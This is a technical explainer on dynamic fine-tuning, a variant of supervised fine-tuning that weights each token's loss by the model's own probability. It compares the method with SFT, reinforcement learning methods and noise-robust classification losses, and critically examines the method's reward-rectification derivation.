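# Dynamic fine-tuning: weighting each token's training loss by the model's own probability

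## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the gap between them

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is a variant of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, using example answers. DFT changes one line of the training code. Understanding that line and the reason for changing it requires some background on how language models produce text and on reinforcement learning, the main alternative to training on examples.

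### From logits to a loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

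$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to 1, so making one token more likely makes at least one other less likely. To generate an answer, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. At each position in an answer, the model receives the prompt and the correct text so far, and assigns a probability p to the answer's next token (the target token). The loss at that position is −log p, called the cross-entropy loss or negative log-likelihood. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the total loss.

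For example, suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the example answer is "The answer is 14." The probabilities below are invented but follow a typical pattern.

| Text so far, after the prompt | Target token | p | Loss −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The | answer | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The answer | is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The answer is | 14 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The answer is 14 | . | 0.90 | 0.11 |

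The losses add up to about 4.93. This equals −log of 0.0072, the product of the five probabilities, which is the chance that the model would write exactly this answer unaided. About 60% of the loss comes from "14", where the model presumably favours 20, the result of adding before multiplying. The loss on "The" has nothing to do with arithmetic, since the model might have begun just as acceptably with "It" or the number itself. Cross-entropy treats an unfamiliar phrasing and an unfamiliar fact the same way because it depends only on p.

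### Learning from sampled answers

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and a reward function scores them. For a maths problem the reward can be as simple as 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The field calls the model a policy and writes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to answer y on prompt x. The aim is to maximise the average reward $r(x,y)$ over the model's own answers, and the policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that increases this average fastest:

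$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The formula follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns a sum over every possible answer into an average that sampling can estimate. The model writes some answers, and each update raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward. Suppose the model answers the prompt above four times, once with 14 and three times with 20. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so only the correct answer contributes to the update. Most implementations first subtract a baseline such as the mean reward, here 0.25, so that the update also directly lowers the log-probability of the wrong answers.

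SFT can train a model towards text that it would almost never have written, whereas the policy gradient only reweights text the model already writes. If all four samples are wrong, the policy gradient provides no training signal. Many set-ups also limit how far the model can move by penalising the KL divergence, a measure of how much its output distribution has changed since before training.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of samples. Because the model changes between steps, PPO multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. A second network, called the critic or value model, estimates the expected reward, which serves as the baseline.

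Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this gives the correct answer +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classifies PPO and GRPO as methods that learn from recently generated samples. This kind of training is also called reinforcement fine-tuning.

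Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, compared with the starting model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a theoretical and experimental study of why reinforcement learning helps, treats DPO as classification over whole answers.

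Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer to SFT. The model answers each prompt several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and SFT runs on the rest. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes the method as an extension of best-of-n inference, in which a system generates n answers and returns the best. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is usually abbreviated RFT, which can also stand for reinforcement fine-tuning.

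| Method | Samples from the model | Reward or checker | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes, before training | Yes | No |
| DPO | Not during training | No | Yes |
| PPO | Yes, throughout | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Yes, in groups, throughout | Yes | No |

Sampling also makes results harder to measure, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Avg@16 is the mean accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem. Pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of the 16 answers solves. A model that always solves half the problems and always fails the other half scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves every problem on 8 of 16 attempts also has an Avg@16 of 50%, but its Pass@16 is 100%.

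### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

By early 2025 several groups had noticed that models trained with SFT did well on tasks like those in the training data and poorly on variations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this observation its slogan. The paper used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, and two tasks whose rules could be changed between training and testing. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In V-IRL, a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and an image version.

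Chu and colleagues first used SFT to give the model a usable output format. From that checkpoint, they continued training with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute for each. The figures below are success rates on GeneralPoints and per-step accuracy on V-IRL, both under the changed rules.

| Task, with changed rules | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
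| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO's gains on the card game are modest. Most of the difference between PPO and SFT comes from the collapse in performance under SFT, especially in text navigation, where a model that had got about four in five steps right ended up getting almost none right. PPO had a larger advantage when the cards' appearance changed instead of the rules. When models were trained on black suits and tested on red ones, PPO raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, while further SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

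Two details qualify the slogan. First, the PPO runs let the model revise its answer after feedback from a verifier, and with only one verification step, the gain on the changed card rules shrank to about half a percentage point. Second, PPO needed SFT to work. Every run that started directly from the base model failed because the model's output was too rambling for the reward function to score. PPO also failed to restore the performance of a checkpoint that had gone through too much SFT.

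Later results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also support this view. One test, on text summarisation, kept the DPO loss, the preference data and the starting checkpoint fixed and changed only the source of the training answers. With GPT-4o as judge, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time after training on the original pairs and 56.1% after training on its own fresh samples, which a reward model had ranked. The explanation consistent with the paper's other tests is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a simple judge is easier to learn from limited data and narrows the search for a good model. This evidence concerns preference training and applies to SFT only by analogy.

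The other half of the slogan, that SFT memorizes, has held up less well. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on GeneralPoints and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When they gave SFT models Sokoban prompts with new names for the four moves but scored the answers by the old names, success returned to 90% or more. The models could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. Training on prompts with randomly chosen names for the moves raised success on unseen names from zero to between 84% and 92%.

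Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. For those, Lin and colleagues had to add chain-of-thought examples, which spell out the intermediate reasoning. SFT with both varied prompts and these examples matched or beat GRPO on most of their tests. The examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned that way, but it is weaker evidence about SFT on answers from other sources.

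Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison gives SFT too little data. In their set-up, GRPO sampled eight answers per maths problem while SFT received one. With that single answer, SFT on Qwen2.5-7B kept up with GRPO in mathematics but trailed on reasoning tasks in other subjects. When they matched the total number of answers, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, SFT caught up in those subjects too. SFT on their best mixture of answers surpassed GRPO, and 90% of that mixture came from the GRPO-trained model.

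Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, traced SFT's poor transfer to other subjects to a different cause, the length of training. After one pass over 20,480 long chain-of-thought solutions to maths problems, Qwen3-14B-Base showed the familiar pattern of better mathematics and little or no benefit elsewhere. After eight passes, it scored 55.1% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, up from the base model's 37.5%, and 63.3% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, up from 44.1%. These gains show that SFT can transfer, but not whether reinforcement learning would transfer better. The data mattered as well. When trained on solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems, the same model fell to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and lost three points even on the maths test MATH500.

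Others have reproduced the gap Chu and colleagues measured, but it depends on how varied the prompts are, how many answers the model gets and who wrote them, and how long training lasts.

### When only correct examples exist

SFT is worth improving even if reinforcement learning generalises at least as well under ordinary conditions, because SFT is often the only option. PPO and GRPO need a reward, which requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can do this for sums and for code with tests, but not for a legal opinion or a clinical note. DPO needs rejected answers, which a collection of expert work does not contain. Sampling thousands of answers during training also takes a lot of compute, and the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

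Better SFT would matter even where a reward exists. Lin and colleagues and Chu and colleagues all had to run a little SFT before reinforcement learning, because their base models almost never earned a positive reward. The remedies in the previous section mostly improve the data, and some need a model already trained with reinforcement learning to write the answers. Someone with only a fixed set of correct examples can still change the loss.

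Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each target token's cross-entropy loss by p, the probability the model already gives that token, and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Tokens with a low p therefore affect the model much less than they do in standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method on the premise that the weakness of SFT lies in its gradient, which the paper rewrites as a policy gradient with a problematic reward. Ren and colleagues list the paper among those that trained on answers of uneven quality, so the weakness could also come from the data. Yongliang Wu and his co-authors released the method as a preprint in August 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

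## The loss and its gradient

If $p_t$ is the probability of the t-th target token in an answer of T tokens, the losses for standard SFT and for DFT are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg, short for stop-gradient, marks the multiplier as a constant. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, calls this operation `detach`. In PyTorch-style code, the two losses differ only in the last line:

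```python
logp = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=-1)           # log-probability of every token
logp = logp.gather(-1, targets[..., None])[..., 0]  # keep only the target token's
sft_loss = -logp
dft_loss = -logp.exp().detach() * logp
```

Wu and colleagues get the same result by multiplying the ordinary cross-entropy loss by the detached probability. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, users only need to set the option `loss_type="dft"`, according to the library's documentation, *SFT Trainer*.

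The computation that gives $\log p_t$ also gives $p_t$, so DFT needs no extra pass through the network. It also needs no reward and no reference model (a second, frozen model used for comparison, such as the starting checkpoint in DPO). Wu and colleagues consider the lack of a reference model an advantage over importance-weighted SFT, a concurrent method that needs one to compute its weights.

### Maximising p instead of log p

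By the chain rule, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. DFT multiplies this by p again, and the two factors cancel:

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,\nabla \log p \;=\; -\,p \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{p} \;=\; -\nabla p$$

A DFT update is therefore exactly the update for minimising $-\sum_t p_t$. Wu and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes DFT as essentially equivalent to its own "−p" objective. Replacing the last line of the DFT code with `-logp.exp()` would give the same gradient without a stop-gradient.

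SFT raises the sum of the logarithms of the target tokens' probabilities, while DFT raises the sum of the probabilities. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. The sum of the probabilities is the number of tokens the model would get right on average if it sampled each one once, given the correct preceding text.

In the earlier example, "The answer is 14.", the five probabilities add up to 2.65. Raising the probability of "14" from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles their product, while raising that of "answer" from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies it by only 1.1. Both changes add 0.05 to the sum, so DFT does not favor the first and will usually make whichever change is easier.

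The two objectives also have different optima when the same text can continue in more than one way. Suppose 60% of the answers to some prompt begin with "The" and 40% with "It". The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches those frequencies. Under DFT, a model that gives "The" probability a (and "It" the rest) scores 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) on average, which is highest when a = 1. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the general result as a proposition that, in the limit of training, DFT puts all probability on the most common continuation in the data. The paper also reports that probability concentrates rapidly on the top-ranked token during training.

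### Which tokens drive learning

The gradient of p depends on p itself, because the probabilities come out of a softmax. If $z_y$ is the logit of the target token and $z_j$ is the logit of any other token, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_y} = p\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j} = -\,p\,p_j$$

DFT raises the target token's logit with strength p(1 − p). SFT raises it with strength 1 − p, because its gradient is divided by p. Li and colleagues prove a lemma that gives both expressions as special cases.

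| Target probability p | SFT, 1 − p | DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Under SFT, a token with probability 0.01 gets about ten times the push of a token at 0.9. Under DFT, it gets about a ninth as much. DFT pushes hardest on tokens at 0.5, while tokens at 0.01 and 0.99 both get a push of only 0.0099. The model has almost nothing left to learn about the token at 0.99, but it has almost everything left to learn about the token at 0.01, where the weight has removed most of the signal.

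In the arithmetic example, "14" accounts for 40% of the total push on the correct tokens' logits under SFT and 6% under DFT. DFT pushes about five times as hard on "answer" as on "14", even though "14" is where the model gets the sum wrong. Like SFT, DFT treats an unfamiliar phrasing and an unfamiliar fact alike, but it pushes much more weakly on both. Whether that helps depends on whether the low-probability tokens in the training data are mostly unfamiliar phrasings or unfamiliar facts.

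Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, make the same objection by looking at the distribution a loss pulls the model towards. SFT pulls it towards probability 1 for the observed token and 0 for everything else. They show that weighting a token's loss by a constant w between 0 and 1 amounts to pulling the model towards a mixture, with weight w on the observed token and weight 1 − w on the model's own current distribution. The model's own distribution adds no gradient, because the model already matches it. DFT sets w = p, so for "14", with p = 0.05, the mixture gives a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. DFT therefore pulls "14" from 0.05 towards about 0.10, rather than towards 1 as SFT does.

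DFT still raises the target's probability p, so it can eventually teach an unlikely token, but it starts very slowly. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, training adjusts their logits directly in very small steps, and both losses use the same learning rate. Integrating the gradients above then shows that DFT needs about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, but only about 1.3 times as many to raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. A real network shares its parameters across tokens, so progress on one token can help or hurt another and these factors will differ, but the slow start at low p should remain.

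SFT concentrates its updates on unlikely tokens, but no single token can produce an arbitrarily large gradient at the logits. Wu and colleagues write that cross-entropy amplifies updates for unlikely tokens by a factor of 1/p, which would be 100 for a token with probability 0.01. That factor is correct, but it multiplies the gradient of p, which is itself proportional to p when p is small. At the logits the two factors cancel and leave 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a different token weighting, makes the same observation.

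### Why the weight has to be a constant

Without the stop-gradient, the DFT code would minimise −p log p, with p varying in both places. This is a very different loss, as a short derivation shows. The product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big(-p \log p\big) = -(1 + \log p)$$

which is zero at p = 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that point the derivative is negative, so lowering the loss means raising p, as intended. Below it the derivative is positive, and lowering the loss means lowering p. For "14", at 0.05, the derivative is about +2.0, so training on the correct answer would make the model less likely to give it. The function −p log p is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, and gradient descent on one token would head for whichever end lies on its side of 0.37. With the stop-gradient in place, the derivative with respect to p is −1 everywhere.

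When Wu and colleagues compare DFT with other losses, they write the DFT loss as −p log p. This shorthand gives the right loss value but the wrong gradient. Implementing it literally would train the model to lower the probability of every target token that starts below 0.37.

The DFT loss can also mislead when the code is correct. As training raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.37, its DFT loss rises from 0.15 to 0.37, then starts to fall. A rising DFT loss can therefore mean that the model is learning its hardest tokens. Ordinary cross-entropy or the mean target probability is easier to interpret as a measure of progress.

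### Focal loss and noise-robust losses

Wu and colleagues contrast DFT with focal loss, a loss introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images. Focal loss concentrates training on examples the model gets wrong, so that the ones it already handles well do not dominate. It is defined as $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$, where γ is a positive number chosen by the user. With γ = 1, the factor multiplying $-\log p$ is 0.1 for a target with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a target with probability 0.01. DFT's factors for the same targets are 0.9 and 0.01.

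Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that underfitting used to be the main problem, whereas the main problems for large language models are overfitting and memorization. This is plausible for a model that already knows most of what the examples contain, but it poorly describes fine-tuning meant to teach something new, where underfitting is still the danger.

DFT is much closer to some of the losses that researchers developed for image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. One such loss is mean absolute error, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest). With a softmax output, this sum equals 2 − 2p. Its gradient is −2∇p, twice that of DFT, so apart from this constant factor, DFT is mean absolute error applied to each token, with the vocabulary as the set of classes.

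Mean absolute error is attractive because it is provably robust to a certain kind of label noise. Its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. If some labels are replaced with wrong ones chosen evenly from the other classes, the wrong labels only add a constant to the loss and scale down the useful part. The best classifier for the noisy data is therefore also the best for the clean data, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (c − 1)/c for c classes. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, credit the proof to earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues. The guarantee does not carry over directly to fine-tuning on written answers, because mistakes in a worked solution are not random draws from the vocabulary and usually resemble correct steps.

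Zhang and Sabuncu also found a serious drawback to mean absolute error. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with clean labels, a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% test accuracy after 7 passes over the data. With mean absolute error, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes was 38.29%. They attributed this to the missing factor of 1/p, which makes training concentrate on difficult images. Without it, they argued, training treats every image equally.

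Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, used the logit calculation above to reject the claim that mean absolute error treats examples equally. The loss has the largest effect on the logits for images whose labelled class has a probability near 0.5, and almost none for those near 0. The same correction applies to DFT. Wu and colleagues describe it as applying a uniform factor of 1, which is true of the gradient of p but not of the effect on the logits.

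Wang and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, after giving 40% of the training images wrong labels. The figures show how often each trained network reproduced its training labels and how accurately it classified new images.

| Loss | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct labels reproduced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.0% | 96.2% | 63.3% |
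| Mean absolute error | 8.1% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 6.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The model trained with mean absolute error learned almost none of the wrong labels, but it also failed to learn a quarter of the correct ones, so test accuracy barely improved. IMAE, the method Wang and colleagues proposed, still gives the most weight to images whose labels have a probability p near 0.5, but the weight is exp(Tp(1 − p)), with T set by the user. They attribute its success to larger differences in weight between images. The IMAE weight also never falls below 1, so images with unlikely labels still contribute to training, which may partly explain why it works better. With T = 8, an image at 0.5 counts about 7 times as much as one at 0.01, compared with 25 times under mean absolute error.

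Zhang and Sabuncu's own remedy was generalised cross-entropy, a loss that lies between the two extremes:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

The loss $(1 - p^q)/q$ approaches $-\log p$ as q approaches 0. At q = 1 it is $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. For values of q between 0 and 1, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. A token with probability 0.01 keeps a tenth of its SFT gradient when q is 0.5, and a hundredth under DFT. Li and colleagues use the same formula, with α in place of q, to define a wider family of objectives for language models.

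These experiments suggest both why DFT might work and where it might not. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains the robustness in a way that also fits language models. Mean absolute error reduces the gradient of misclassified examples, which may be the corrupted ones. This is likely to help only if the model's predictions are already somewhat reliable. An untrained classifier with 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of about 0.01, where the gradient of a loss linear in p is a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient. That alone would slow early training on CIFAR-100. A pretrained language model often starts with much higher probabilities on the correct tokens. Li and colleagues measured a mean target probability of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths solutions before any fine-tuning. On puzzles that use letters drawn out of keyboard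 characters, which pretraining had not prepared the models for, the mean was about 0.01, no better than for the untrained image classifier.

### The size of the gradient and the learning rate

DFT multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability p, which is below 1, and does nothing to compensate, so it shrinks the total gradient as well as redistributing it. If m is the mean of p, the total push on the correct tokens' logits is at most a fraction m of its value under SFT. The average push is 1 − m under SFT, while under DFT it is the average of p(1 − p), or m minus the average of p². Since the average of p² is at least m², the DFT average is at most m(1 − m).

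On the data that Li and colleagues measured, DFT therefore keeps at most 81% of the push for maths, about 50% for medical reasoning and about 1% for the puzzles. The true fraction can be far lower. If 80% of tokens have a probability of 1 and the other 20% have a probability of 0.05, the mean is still 0.81, but DFT keeps only 5% of the push. In the arithmetic example, the mean is 0.53 and DFT keeps 34%.

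This makes comparisons between the two losses harder to interpret. In plain gradient descent, halving every gradient has the same effect as halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If SFT damages a model at some learning rate and DFT does not, the difference may come entirely from DFT's smaller steps rather than from how it weights tokens, and SFT might have done as well at a lower learning rate.

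Wu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A constant factor applied to all gradients mostly cancels out, so multiplying the SFT loss by a small constant would not be an adequate control. DFT's factor differs from token to token and grows as training raises the probabilities, so AdamW removes only part of its effect. A fair comparison has to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and Wu and colleagues did run both losses at four learning rates on one model.

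## The reward-rectification argument and its tests

Wu and colleagues derived the weight p by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient, not by looking for a noise-robust loss. The rewritten gradient contains a factor of 1/π, which they took for a flaw in the reward and removed by multiplying the loss by π. They call this correction reward rectification. The algebra is correct, but the factor causes little of the harm they attribute to it, and the method they tested differs slightly from the one they derived.

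### Rewriting the SFT gradient

Take one prompt x with one example answer y\*. The SFT gradient is $-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. It can also be written as a sum over every answer y the model could give, using an indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that is 1 for the example answer and 0 for all others:

$$-\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

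Nothing has changed yet, because every term but one is zero. The next step multiplies and divides each term by the model's probability for that answer:

$$-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A sum weighted by $\pi_\theta$ is an average over answers drawn from the model, so this equals

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

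This is the policy gradient with two factors in place of the reward, and a minus sign because SFT minimises a loss. Wu and colleagues interpret $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ as the reward and $1/\pi_\theta$ as an importance weight.

In the arithmetic example, the model assigned a probability of 0.0072 to "The answer is 14." On this interpretation, it earns a reward on 0.72% of its attempts, and the importance weight multiplies each reward by 1/0.0072, or about 139. A less likely answer would earn a reward less often and get a larger weight. Wu and colleagues consider this reward ill-posed and argue that it makes training unstable and prone to overfitting. They call the weight "a fundamental cause" of SFT's poor generalization, though in the conference paper's abstract they write more cautiously that the reward structure "may severely restrict" generalization.

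Their remedy is to multiply the gradient by $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, held constant, which cancels the importance weight:

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

DFT removes the importance weight, so every example answer gets a reward of 1, however low its probability under the model. Wu and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. The comparison is loose, because a checker would also accept "It is 14" or a bare "14", whereas this reward is 0 for anything except the exact words of the example. The reward is therefore still sparse, which Wu and colleagues regard as unavoidable in SFT.

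### Why the importance weight is mostly harmless

Large importance weights are a problem when an algorithm estimates an average by sampling. If someone did train on "The answer is 14." by sampling from the model, about 138 of every 139 samples would contribute nothing, and the other would contribute 139 times its usual gradient. The estimate would be right on average but extremely noisy, because the factor multiplying the gradient would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/π − 1, or about 138.

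SFT takes each answer from the dataset instead of sampling it from the model, and computes one gradient with a coefficient of exactly 1. The 1/π in the derivation cancels the π introduced in the same step, so it adds no sampling variance. SFT gradients do vary between batches because the examples differ, but 1/π does not contribute to this variation.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, credit the DFT paper with showing that SFT has unbounded variance as the model's probabilities approach zero. In the revised DFT paper, Wu and colleagues drop the word "variance" and argue instead that the gradient can "grow disproportionately" when the example answer is unlikely.

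That is also an overstatement, because the factor of 1/p cancels out at the logits, as the previous section explained. The target token's logit gets a push of 1 − p, and the opposite pushes on the other logits add up to the same amount. The length of the whole gradient vector at one position is therefore

$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}$$

Suppose an answer has 400 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole answer, π, is 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹, so the importance weight 1/π is about 10³⁹. But the SFT gradient with respect to the logits at all 400 positions has a length of at most 5.7. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters can be much larger, because it also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, but it isn't larger by a factor of 1/π.

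The diagnosis is right only that SFT emphasizes unlikely tokens. This may well affect generalization, but rewriting SFT as a policy gradient cannot show which emphasis is better. Any weighted version of SFT can be rewritten in the same way, and a weight w on the example answer gives an implied reward of w/π. Requiring that reward to be the same for every example gives w = π, while requiring every example to have the same coefficient in the ordinary SFT gradient gives w = 1, which is SFT. Preferring the first requirement assumes that the goal is to maximize an exact-match reward on the model's own answers. If the goal is instead to reproduce the range of answers in the data, there is no reason to see 1/π as a flaw.

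According to Wu and colleagues, *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Bo Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, but proposes different remedies, such as a smaller learning rate.

In the latest version of their paper, Wu and colleagues reply that they use the reinforcement-learning form "solely as a theoretical lens". This answers the objection about sampling, because if the rewriting is only a way of looking at the gradient, it does not matter that SFT never draws a sample. But the rewriting can then only suggest a weight, not justify it, so the case for DFT has to rest on experiments. An earlier revision lacks both this wording and the experiment that tests the derivation most directly, which compares different ways to compute the weight.

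### From whole answers to tokens

Every π in the derivation is the probability of a whole answer, but DFT weights each token by its own probability. Wu and colleagues explain the change in two sentences, saying that weights computed over whole answers can cause numerical instability and that PPO also works token by token.

Such weights would make training unstable. A weight of 10⁻³⁹ is too small for the usual 32-bit format to store at full precision. AdamW cannot compensate, because it adds a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by, so gradients far below that constant barely change the model's parameters. The weights would also vary enormously with answer length. With the same probability of 0.8 per token, a 100-token answer would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 10²⁹ times that of the 400-token answer. The shortest and most predictable examples would therefore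 dominate training.

PPO is a weak precedent, though, because its importance weight is a ratio that starts at 1 and usually stays close to it. Ignoring the ratios for the other tokens in the answer therefore often changes little. DFT's weight is a plain probability, and ignoring the other 399 probabilities in the long answer raises it from about 10⁻³⁹ to 0.8.

The token version is therefore a different method from the one in the derivation, not an approximation of it. A whole-answer weight multiplies the loss of every token in an answer by the same number, so it changes how much each answer counts but leaves the balance between its tokens as it was under SFT. In the arithmetic example, "14" would keep its 40% share of the push, whereas token weights cut that share to 6%.

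Wu and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised for mathematics. They also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for an answer of T tokens is the whole-answer probability raised to the power 1/T. Like the whole-answer probability, it gives every token the same weight, but it does not shrink towards zero as answers get longer. The scores are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks, with the SFT score from their main experiment added for comparison.

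| Weight on each token's loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.92 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 15.75 |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 17.21 |
| 1 (standard SFT) | 18.01 |
| The token's own probability (DFT) | 31.58 |

Training with the weight that the derivation supports barely changed the model, presumably because the updates were close to zero. That alone would be a numerical failure and only weak evidence against the theory. The geometric mean is a better test because it avoids the numerical problem, and it still did slightly worse than SFT.

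The geometric mean also helps test whether DFT works by making smaller updates. In the arithmetic example it is 0.37, so this weighting keeps 37% of SFT's total push on the correct tokens, while DFT keeps 34%. The two shrink the gradient by similar amounts and differ mainly in which tokens they shrink most, though the proportions may be further apart on real training data. The result suggests that most of DFT's gain on this model comes from shifting emphasis among the tokens of the same answer, which a whole-answer weight cannot do, rather than from smaller updates. The comparison covers only one model, which had already learned a good deal of mathematics.

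The token version does have an exact interpretation as reinforcement learning, for a much simpler task. Let $s_t$ be the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the example answer, and let a be a token that the model samples next. Then

$$\nabla p_t = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = y_t^*]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\big]$$

In this task, the model is given part of the expert's text and chooses one token. It gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The next round starts from the expert's text regardless of the model's choice. The model's expected total reward is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the expert's tokens, the quantity DFT increases.

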